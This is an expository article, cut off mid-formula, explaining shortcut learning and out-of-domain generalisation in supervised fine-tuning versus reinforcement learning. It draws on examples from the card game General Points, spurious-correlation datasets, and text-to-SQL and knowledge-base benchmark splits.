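# Shortcut learning and out-of-domain generalisation in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

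## Shortcuts, domains and the two training methods

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a pattern peculiar to its training data. The model scores well on tests that resemble that data but fails when the pattern is absent. In large language models, the problem arises during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task. The two main fine-tuning methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on reference answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on its own answers after a program has scored them.

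In the card game General Points, the player receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 solved hands that showed only the answers, without working. Every training prompt stated that J, Q and K count as 10, and under that rule the model solved 71% of test hands. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that J, Q and K count as 5, the success rate fell to zero.

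With a jack and three twos, (5 × 2 + 2) × 2 is correct under the new rule, while 10 × 2 + 2 + 2 was correct only under the old one. To see which mistake the model was making, Lin and colleagues kept the new sentence in the prompt but scored the answers by the old rule, and 68% were correct. So the model could still produce formulas that make 24, but its answers no longer depended on the sentence that fixes the value of a jack. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 61% under the training rule and 23% with face cards at 5. Only 1% of its answers to the new prompt were correct by the old rule, so its errors need some other explanation.

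### Shortcut and intended solution

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically. The intended solution is the rule the task's designers want, which works on both. The paper's toy example is a small network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures of this kind, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer predicted shape, because it had been sorting by position.

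At least three rules fit those training pictures: sort by shape, sort by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Accuracy on similar pictures doesn't show which rule a model learned. Varying the size of the objects would expose a model that counts pixels, but not one that sorts by position. Passing a changed test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the test breaks, even when a paper reports the result as evidence that a model "generalises".

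Geirhos and colleagues also grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People favour shape over position, but nothing in the training pictures makes shape the right choice. In the card game, the prompt states the intended rule, which leaves little room for argument about what the model should have done. Practical cases are messier. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from the hospital's pneumonia rate.

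### Memorisation, shortcut use and lost skills

The word "memorisation" often covers three different failures. The first is verbatim recall. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced both the card game and the slogan in its title, defines memorisation in a footnote as the capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples. A model that could do nothing else would fail on any new hand, even under the old rule. The second is reliance on a shortcut. A model that relies on one can succeed on any number of new examples, provided they share the regularity that the shortcut uses. The third is loss of skills, which researchers usually call forgetting. The fine-tuned model can no longer do something that the base model (the model before the fine-tuning under study) could do. Only a comparison with the base model can reveal this loss.

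Chu and colleagues' evidence for memorisation is mostly failure under a changed rule, which does not by itself show copying. The card game also cannot fully separate the three failures. A deck yields only 1,820 different four-card hands if suits and order are ignored, so 10,000 training examples probably include most of the solvable ones, and a model could do well under the old rule by recalling formulas. Lin and colleagues also tracked how often answers followed the card values stated in the prompt. The rate was high at the start of training and then fell quickly, which looks as much like a lost skill as an acquired shortcut.

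### In-domain and out-of-domain

Test data are in-domain (ID) if they come from the same process as the training data, and out-of-domain (OOD), or "out-of-distribution" in many papers, if they come from a different one. The label is relative to one stage of training, and the model may well have seen similar material in an earlier stage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, counts every benchmark except GSM8K and MATH as out-of-domain because the RL stage used only questions related to those two. The other benchmarks also test mathematics, however, and the preceding SFT stage had used a wider set of questions. By contrast, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics and tested on twelve other tasks, including science, action planning and multilingual reasoning.

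Five kinds of shift recur in the experiments:

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rule | A rule that the prompt states | Face cards count as 5 instead of 10 |
| Harder instance | Size or difficulty, under the same rules | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle: training on a 6 × 6 grid with one box, testing on 10 × 10 with two |
| Unseen template or schema | The fixed pattern of a question or answer, or the tables and columns of the database behind it | Training on a shop's database, testing on a hospital's |
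| New dataset | The source of the questions, within one subject | Training on GSM8K and MATH, testing on another mathematics benchmark |
| New subject | The field itself | Training on mathematics, testing on science |

Actual tests often mix these kinds of shift. In the OOD version of the game that Chu and colleagues used, J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13. This changes the rule and introduces numbers above 10, which the training hands never contained. Lin and colleagues class that test as a mixed shift, and a failure on it could come from either the new rule or the new numbers. Chu and colleagues also varied appearance alone, training a vision model on black suits and testing it on red ones.

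### The SFT loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. SFT takes a prompt x and a reference answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and adjusts the model to reduce the negative log-likelihood of that answer:

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gives probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 at probability 0.9. A ten-token answer with each token at 0.9 has a total loss of 1.05, which corresponds to a 35% chance that the model would write exactly that answer when sampling.

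The SFT loss has no term for whether an answer is correct. With a jack worth 10 and three twos, both 10 × 2 + 2 + 2 and 10 × 2 + 2 × 2 make 24. If the reference answer is the first formula, SFT raises the probability of a plus sign after 10 × 2 + 2 and lowers the probability of a multiplication sign, even though either would be correct.

For reasoning models, the reference answer usually contains a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning steps written out before the final answer, and the loss covers both parts. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) claim in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that training on long reasoning forces a model to internalise the causal structure of a problem instead of exploiting surface correlations. That seems too strong as a claim about the loss, which falls whenever the model gets better at predicting the reasoning tokens, even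 if it does so through surface correlations. For example, if every worked solution began by setting the jack to 10, the card-game shortcut would still be available to the model.

### The RL objective and group-relative advantage

RL needs no reference answer of this kind. The model samples a complete answer, called a rollout, and a program returns a reward r. Training seeks to raise the average reward, often with a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

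J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and over answers that the current model p samples, p₀ is the reference model (typically the model before RL), and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a reward for mathematics and code that checks whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. The reward also includes a component for the required format but does not score the content of the reasoning.

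KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the formula, it is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the models agree everywhere. If the reference model splits two tokens 50–50 and the trained model splits them 90–10, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so their order matters. A large value means the model has changed a lot, for better or worse. The penalty's weight, β, also varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* gives it as 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* as 0.001, while Lin and colleagues set it to zero. Researchers also compute the divergence after training, to compare how far SFT and RL have moved a model.

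Chu and colleagues used an RL algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO drops the second network. It samples several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

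Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 2 of the model's 8 rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a mistaken one. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, and clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by much at once.

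*OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to the clipping rule, points out that the exact figures depend on a convention. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 when computing the variance gives a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. More importantly, when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the rewards have no spread. Every advantage is then zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the reward doesn't change the model. RL therefore depends on a model that already succeeds some of the time.

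The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that advantages are larger in groups where nearly all rollouts are correct or nearly all are incorrect, because the rewards in those groups have a small standard deviation. A single correct rollout among eight has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct rollout when four of the eight are correct.

### On-policy data and the order of training

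*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and RL with one formula, in which each update is the gradient of an answer's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the coefficient is always 1 and the answers come from a fixed dataset. In GRPO, an RL method, the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. The answers come from the current model, which makes them on-policy data, while answers from people or other models are off-policy. Changing from SFT to RL therefore changes both where the answers come from and whether training can make bad answers less likely.

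Some methods change the training answers but keep the SFT loss. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples answers from a model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest much as SFT does. DeepSeek's researchers ran it once with answers from the frozen starting model and once on-policy, with answers from the model as it changed. The two versions performed similarly early in training, but the on-policy version later moved clearly ahead on both benchmarks the researchers tracked. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) also keeps the SFT loss and alters off-policy answers to make them more on-policy.

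Developers usually pretrain a model on a large body of text, then apply SFT, then RL, though *DeepSeek-R1* describes one model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to RL, and another, R1, whose training alternated between the two methods. Chu and colleagues followed the usual order. Both arms of their comparison started from a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that had already been through some SFT, so the comparison behind the slogan is between adding RL and adding more SFT. When they skipped the initial SFT, every RL run failed, because the untuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B wrote long, unstructured responses that the scoring program could not extract anything from.

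### The question in testable form

Chu and colleagues tried SFT on more varied data, including errors and corrections, and saw no improvement. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than its data. Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues blame the data instead. Hou and colleagues point out that their RL runs used 8 rollouts per prompt, while their first SFT runs used one correct answer per prompt. When they gave SFT as many rollouts as RL, it generalised about as well as RL.

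If every training prompt sets the jack at 10, a model that takes the value from the prompt and a model that always uses 10 can give identical answers. They then have the same SFT loss and earn the same reward, so neither objective favours the intended solution of taking the value from the prompt. Any advantage of RL has to come from the path that training takes, or from something else that differed between the runs.

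To decide between these views, experimenters could train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with SFT and the other with RL. Both copies would use the same questions and the same number of answers, and either both or neither would write out their reasoning. Training would stop when the copies scored alike in-domain. The experimenters would then test both copies and the original checkpoint on each kind of shift separately. If the slogan is right, the RL copy will do better even when the SFT answers are as varied as the RL rollouts. If the gap closes under those conditions, the earlier difference came from the data.

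## How a dataset comes to offer a shortcut, and why training takes it

The researchers deliberately gave the jack the same value in every training prompt of the card game, but most shortcuts enter a dataset by accident, through the way people collect or generate the examples. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes regularities that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, but if only the waterbird photographs in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, that regularity comes from the sampling. Fine-tuning data for language models probably contain many regularities of the sampling kind, since people or programs write much of the data to order.

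### Where the regularities come from

Annotators can create a shortcut by repeating the same wording. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often used a negation when they wrote a contradicting sentence, so words such as "never" and "nobody" became a sign of contradiction. A model can use such a word to predict contradiction without reading the first sentence.

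In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on 206,175 examples of this task. Only 1,521 of them combined a negation word with the label "follows from". The model scored 82.5% on the whole test set, but 65.7% on the worst of six groups split by label and negation. That group may be harder, but difficulty can't explain the whole gap, because a training method that concentrated on the group with the highest loss, and stopped early, reached 77.7% on its worst group.

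Templates produce similar cues more easily. If a program writes arithmetic problems and ends every subtraction problem with "How many are left?", a model can choose the operation from those four words. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes large accuracy gains from fine-tuning on generated questions about cause and effect. It also mentions a similar study that did not check whether its gains came from reasoning or from shortcuts.

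A small set of schemas can also create a shortcut in database questions. If "customer" always refers to the same column in the training databases, a model can memorise the column's name instead of looking it up in the schema in the prompt.

A prompt that never varies, by contrast, can't help a model tell training examples apart. As in the card game, the model can ignore it without doing worse in training.

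The style of a single teacher model is also constant, but it lies in the answers, where SFT trains the model to reproduce it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a causal account of this. Whoever curates the data determines both the task content and a style or persona, and fine-tuning treats the two as one signal. On this account, the model's answers are a mixture over personas:

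P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) · P(persona | prompt)

Fine-tuning makes the persona in the data more likely on every prompt, including prompts on subjects the data never covered. An answer in a copied style can still be correct, but the style does harm when it includes part of the method, such as always setting up an equation, and a new task needs a different method.

### A cue that is right 950 times in 1,000

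Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, half labelled "yes" and half "no", and the intended rule is always right, both on this dataset and on any test data. A certain word appears in 475 of the "yes" examples and 25 of the "no" examples. A rule that answers "yes" when the word is present and "no" when it is absent is therefore right 950 times, scoring 95% in-domain. The same rule scores 50% on test data where the word is equally common under both labels, and 5% where the pattern is reversed.

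Suppose also that each answer is a single token. A model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its average SFT loss is 0.693. The best model that uses only the cue gives a probability of 0.95 to the label the cue indicates. Its loss is 0.051 on each of the 950 ordinary examples and 3.00 on each of the 50 exceptions, for an average of 0.199. Learning the cue alone therefore removes 71% of the initial loss.

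At this point the intended rule would give a lower loss than the cue alone, because it could bring the loss close to zero. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 50 exceptions, but a large model can also remove that part by following the cue and memorising the exceptions. It then fits the training data perfectly but still scores about 95% on new in-domain examples and 50% on examples where the cue is uninformative.

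Sagawa and colleagues built an image dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. A standard image network, ResNet-50, classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their share of the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst combination.

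A rule that used only the background would score 0% on waterbirds on land, so the network had also learned something about the birds. It seems to have learned the background first. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give. Waterbirds were also the rarer class, which may partly explain that low score.

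*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a network memorises exceptions to the cue, instead of learning the intended rule more fully, when doing so requires less memorisation overall. In the toy case, the cue leaves 50 examples to memorise. If the evidence for the intended rule is noisy, and the rule as the model can learn it misjudges 100 examples, training would favour the cue, whereas it would favour the intended rule if that rule misjudged only 10.

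The researchers tested the idea on 3,000 simulated examples in which the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time and was much less noisy than the intended feature. They gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss. A small model that could not memorise every example had an error of 28.5% on its worst group, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were the same size, larger models no longer did worse. The proof covers only a linear model and a cue that disagrees with the label in fewer than one example in 2,000, so the evidence for a cue that is right 95% of the time is experimental.

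The account also suggests fixing the problem by discarding common examples until the groups are equal in size. In the toy case, that would leave 100 examples, 25 of each combination, and the cue would no longer predict the label. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the cue, the researchers kept 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full dataset.

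### A cue that is always right

If the cue instead agrees with the label in all 1,000 examples, the cue-only rule and the intended rule both score 100% in-domain. Neither the SFT loss nor an RL reward can then distinguish them, as with the jack that was always worth 10. Inspecting the data won't reveal which rule the model uses. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts from real examples where a cue is present but the label disagrees, and this dataset has none.

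Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, created this situation in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed one pixel in every training picture, with the same position and colour throughout each class. A network trained on the altered pictures scored 15.6% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 94.0% for one trained on the originals and 10% for guessing. The objects in the altered pictures were still recognisable, as the network trained on the originals classified 99.5% of them correctly. When the researchers made the same pixel changes to other pictures, the network trained on altered pictures predicted the class matching the pixel 72% of the time.

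*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a language-model example. Its training data are 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that the positive ones mention ambiance and the negative ones don't. The paper describes a model trained on them as learning to predict positive sentiment when "ambiance" appears. The 4,279 test reviews all break the pattern, so a model that used only this cue would get every one wrong. A pretrained language model can presumably already tell praise from complaint, so it should be less likely than an untrained network to learn the shortcut.

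### What makes one rule easier than another

When several rules fit the data, neural networks tend to learn a simple one, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that transformers, the networks behind current language models, typically learn low-order interactions, which involve few inputs, before higher-order ones. A model can spot "never" from one word, but it must compare many words to decide whether two sentences conflict. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that loss drops as soon as a language model picks up a familiar phrase or syntactic template, even if it has learned nothing about the reasoning.

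Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this preference into a quantity. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, where a rule p has a total cost of

cost = L(p) + N · d(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and d(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because of the rule's errors and uncertainty. In the toy case with 950 agreements, d(p) is 0.286 for the cue-only rule and zero for the intended rule. If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the cue-only rule gives the shorter total up to about 3,500 examples, and the intended rule does beyond that. If the cue is always right, d(p) is zero for both rules, and the intended rule's total stays 1,000 bits longer however much similar data is added.

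To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, with the digit's colour as an easy but unreliable cue. They used how quickly a network learned each rule to estimate how hard that rule was to describe. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape at about the predicted size. In another version, the pictures had watermarks that were hard to learn but predicted the label better than shape did, and networks given enough data switched from shape to the watermarks. More data can therefore stop a network from using a simple shortcut, but it can also lead the network to learn a complicated one. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

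How simple a rule is also depends on the learner. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their star-and-moon network sorted by position because it was fully connected, and that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used that shortcut. They list the training data, the loss and the optimiser as further influences. A preference for simple rules is not always harmful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that performance tended to be higher when the strength of this preference suited the task.

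Pretraining determines much of what is easy for a language model to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that it shortens the description of the intended rule, so a network would need less data to learn it. If pretraining cut the difference in the toy case from 1,000 bits to 200, the switch to the intended rule would come at about 700 examples, and a dataset of 1,000 would be enough. However, their networks started from random weights, so this remains a prediction. Pretraining also makes cues easier to use, since the model already recognises phrases and styles. In the one-pixel experiment, Wu and colleagues first trained a network on the original photographs and then fine-tuned it on the altered ones, but it still learned a solution that generalised badly.

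### Models that tie in-domain and differ elsewhere

Even a full account of what is easy to learn might not predict what a single training run will learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out in-domain data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does 0.7 with two days. Both settings fit the early data, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first and below 5% with the second.

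The same thing happened with BERT. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models, which differed only in their random seeds, agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how much more similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between this difference and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others.

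Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can still differ out of domain. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained image model 30 times from one checkpoint, varying only the seed and the way they initialised new weights. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 1.9 points on pictures with a strong change of contrast. A small out-of-domain gap between one SFT run and one RL run could therefore be due to chance. Repeated runs with different seeds would show how large a gap chance can produce.

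### When a regularity is not a fault

One fair objection is that a model should use whatever predicts the answer. If the toy cue is still right 95% of the time in deployment and the best available version of the intended rule is right 90% of the time, the cue is the better guide. The survey on shortcuts supports part of this argument, noting that the background would be the relevant feature if the task were to classify birds by habitat. A company that sends its model the same prompt every day may lose nothing if the model ignores part of it, and an assistant that works with one shop's database should know that shop's schema.

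A cue is therefore a shortcut only relative to a stated shift, and avoiding it can lower accuracy where there is no shift. In the 2019 experiments on celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on the worst group's loss, using the same strong penalty on large weights in both. Training on the worst group's loss lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5% and raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7%. Someone who cares only about the average, and expects the same mix of faces, would choose ordinary training. But the worst group was already in the training data, so ordinary training would give the people in it poor results even without a shift.

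Deployment can also remove the cue. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was a good predictor in the collected images because it reflected a doctor's opinion. But a clinic that used the classifier to help form that opinion would run it before a doctor had drawn any ink.

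## Holding out templates, schemas and whole datasets

Benchmark designers usually split a dataset at random into training and test examples. Any accidental regularity in the dataset then appears in both sets, so a shortcut that relies on it works as well on the test data as on the training data. To expose the shortcut, designers have to keep whole groups of examples out of training and use them for testing, such as every question built on a certain template.

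Text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, offers several ways to do this. SQL is the standard language for such queries. "Which cities are in Alabama?" might become:

`SELECT city_name FROM city WHERE state_name = 'alabama'`

Here `city` is a table, `city_name` and `state_name` are columns, and `'alabama'` is a value. Researchers have divided text-to-SQL data in four main ways:

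| Split | What training and test still share | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Query templates, schema and source | Wording and values |
| By query template | Schema and source | The query as a whole |
| By database | Source and often query structure | Tables and columns |
| New dataset | The task | The source, and usually the schema and writing conventions |

### Random splits and template splits

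Suppose a dataset has 50 query templates with 20 questions each, and a random split sends each question to the test set with probability 0.2. A template is missing from training only if all 20 of its questions land in the test set, which has probability 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. On average, the model trains on 16 questions from each template, so it can answer a test question by recognising the template and copying names and numbers into the slots, without composing a query. A perfect lookup of this kind would score 100%. If the designer instead trains on 40 whole templates and tests on the other 10, the training and test sets are about the same size as before, but the lookup scores zero.

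The result depends on how often each template recurs. With two questions per template, a random split would leave about 4% of the templates out of training. If each template had only one question, every test question would use a new template, so a random split would already be a template split.

Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) built such a lookup in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*. Their small neural network chose a query template from the training data and marked the words in the question that filled its slots. They tested it on the usual split, which divides the data by question, and on what they called the query split. For the query split, they replaced the values in each query with variables and put all questions with the same resulting query on the same side. The table compares the lookup with a more flexible network that wrote the query token by token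 and could copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Lookup, question split | Lookup, query split | Flexible network, question split | Flexible network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52% | 0% | 59% | 5% |
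| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57% | 0% | 71% | 20% |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0% | 0% | 81% | 74% |

On Advising, the lookup beat the flexible network under the question split, even though it could not produce new queries. The flexible network had also learned mostly to reproduce existing queries. Of its 705 answers on the Advising query split, 5 were correct, and 675 matched another query from the dataset except for the names. On ATIS, 162 of its 347 answers matched no existing template. Some of these contained small errors, such as an extra comma, but others recombined pieces of training queries, which a model has to do to succeed on a new template.

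Academic is the exception. It has almost one query per question, so the two splits are nearly the same, but that doesn't explain why the score is high on both. The flexible network scored only 9% and 4% on the query splits of IMDB and Yelp, which also have little repetition. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic is easy because its questions are simple and regular. All of them begin with "return me", followed by the desired field and sometimes a few conditions.

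The effect also depends on the formal language the answers are written in. When the researchers repeated the comparison on ATIS and GeoQuery with logical formulas instead of SQL, changing the split made little difference. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical formulas, so a split by formula could put one question in the training set and the other in the test set.

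A designer must also decide how much of a query to mask before comparing it with others. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues masked only the values, so a query about cities in Alabama and one about rivers in Florida counted as different, even if both had the form "select a column from a table where another column equals a value". *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks the table and column names too, which keeps all queries of that form on the same side of the split. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues counted 246 distinct queries in GeoQuery, but only 98 patterns when table and column names were also masked.

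The question split measures how well a system copes with new wording, so it is still the right test when the training data cover everything users will ask. *TrustSQL* (2024) puts both familiar and unfamiliar query structures in its test sets for single databases, so researchers can score the two separately.

### New databases and new datasets

A template split within one database still lets a model memorise the schema. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore holds out whole databases. Eleven students wrote 10,181 questions about 200 databases in 138 subject areas, and no database appears in both training and test. The model receives the schema with each question, so it can look up a test database's column names but can't have memorised them during training.

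Yu and colleagues compared this split with a random one on the same collection, after adding 1,659 questions from six older datasets. The system TypeSQL scored higher than SQLNet on the random split (33.0% against 18.3%) but lower on the database split, which tests on new databases (8.2% against 12.4%). TypeSQL relied on column names to interpret words in the question, and its choice of output columns suffered most. Its score on that part of the query fell from 77.3 to 36.4, while its score on SQL keywords fell from 78.4 to 66.2. The choice of split could likewise change whether SFT or RL appears to generalise better.

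A test on unseen databases can still reuse query templates from training. WikiSQL, an earlier dataset of 80,654 questions, also tests models on unseen tables. But every query uses a single table, and more than half of the distinct queries select one column where another equals a given value. A model that picks the right columns could answer most of the test with this one template. *Spider* has more varied queries, but its annotators covered the same list of SQL components for every database, so many structures probably recur there too.

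*Spider* also leaves out some of what makes a new database hard to query. Its designers spelled out abbreviated column names, changing `stu_id` to `student id`, for example. They excluded questions that need outside knowledge and gave the models the values to insert. A company's own database, with cryptic column names and undocumented conventions, would be a larger shift than *Spider*'s unseen schemas.

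Testing on a different dataset changes more than holding out templates or schemas does. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023) evaluated language models on nine text-to-SQL datasets, including *Spider* and all those in the table above. If a model were fine-tuned on one of these and tested on another, the schema, the kinds of questions and the conventions for writing queries would all be new, and it would be impossible to tell from a low score alone which of these caused it.

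A model can lose points just for writing a correct query in a different form from the reference. One question in Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' data asks which state bordering Pennsylvania has the largest population. The reference query sorts the states by population and keeps the top one. The model's query found the largest population and then the state that has it. Both are correct, but the model's query was scored as wrong because it didn't match the reference exactly. *Spider*'s annotators avoided inconsistency by agreeing on one pattern when several were valid. A model trained on their choice may lose points on a dataset whose annotators chose differently.

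Running both queries and comparing the results avoids this problem, but a wrong query can return the right result by chance, for instance when both queries return nothing. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) lists such false positives as a weakness of the method. As a remedy, it mentions generating more databases on which the two queries give different results.

### GrailQA's three levels

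A knowledge base stores facts as relations between things, such as a theatre and its seating capacity. In *Beyond I.I.D.*, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) built GrailQA, a dataset of 64,331 questions about Freebase, a large public knowledge base. They defined three levels of generalisation by comparing the schema items in a question's query, S_q, with all those in the training data, S_train. Schema items are relations, classes of things, and functions such as counting, but not the names of particular people and places.

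- I.i.d. (independent and identically distributed): S_q lies within S_train, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.
- Compositional: S_q lies within S_train, but the query combines the items in a way that training did not cover.
- Zero-shot: S_q contains at least one item that is not in S_train.

If a model has been trained on separate questions about producers, theatres and seating capacity, a question that combines all three for the first time is a compositional test. A question about television programmes is zero-shot if the training data included nothing on television. In GrailQA's test set, a quarter of the questions are i.i.d., a quarter are compositional, and half are zero-shot, drawn from ten subject areas that the researchers kept out of training. The overall score therefore depends on this mix as well as on the model.

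Gu and colleagues trained two versions of a model that writes the query token by token. One used BERT, which represents each word according to its context, and the other used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed representation. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct sets of answers.

| Level | With BERT | With GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. | 53.9 | 51.6 |
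| Compositional | 36.0 | 18.5 |
| Zero-shot | 29.3 | 3.1 |

An i.i.d. test alone would have shown almost no benefit from using BERT instead of GloVe. One zero-shot question asked which home games the Oakland Raiders played. The BERT version found the right relation, the home team in an American football game, even though it was not in the training data. The GloVe version instead chose a relation from the training data that links a sports team to its stadium. Gu and colleagues report that errors of this kind were common with GloVe and much rarer with BERT.

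However, the relative difficulty of the three levels depends on the model. A second kind of model listed possible queries connected to the people and places named in the question, then ranked them. With BERT, it scored 53.9 on compositional questions and 55.7 on zero-shot ones. Because the queries came from the knowledge base, they could include relations that never appeared in training.

"Unseen schema" also means something different for knowledge bases than for text-to-SQL. *Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022) points out that a text-to-SQL model receives the relevant tables as input, while a model that queries a knowledge base must find the relevant part itself and can easily overfit the parts it saw in training. It describes testing on a different knowledge base as a further step, for which researchers still lacked a systematic dataset.

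### Familiar parts in new combinations

A template split does not control how similar the test queries are to the training queries, since a new template may differ from a familiar one by a single condition. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) measured the overlap directly. They wrote a program that generated 239,357 questions, mostly about films, from 443 rules, and called the dataset CFQ. They call the individual rules behind a question its atoms, and combinations of those rules its compounds. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar parts in a new way.

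For both atoms and compounds, the researchers computed

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

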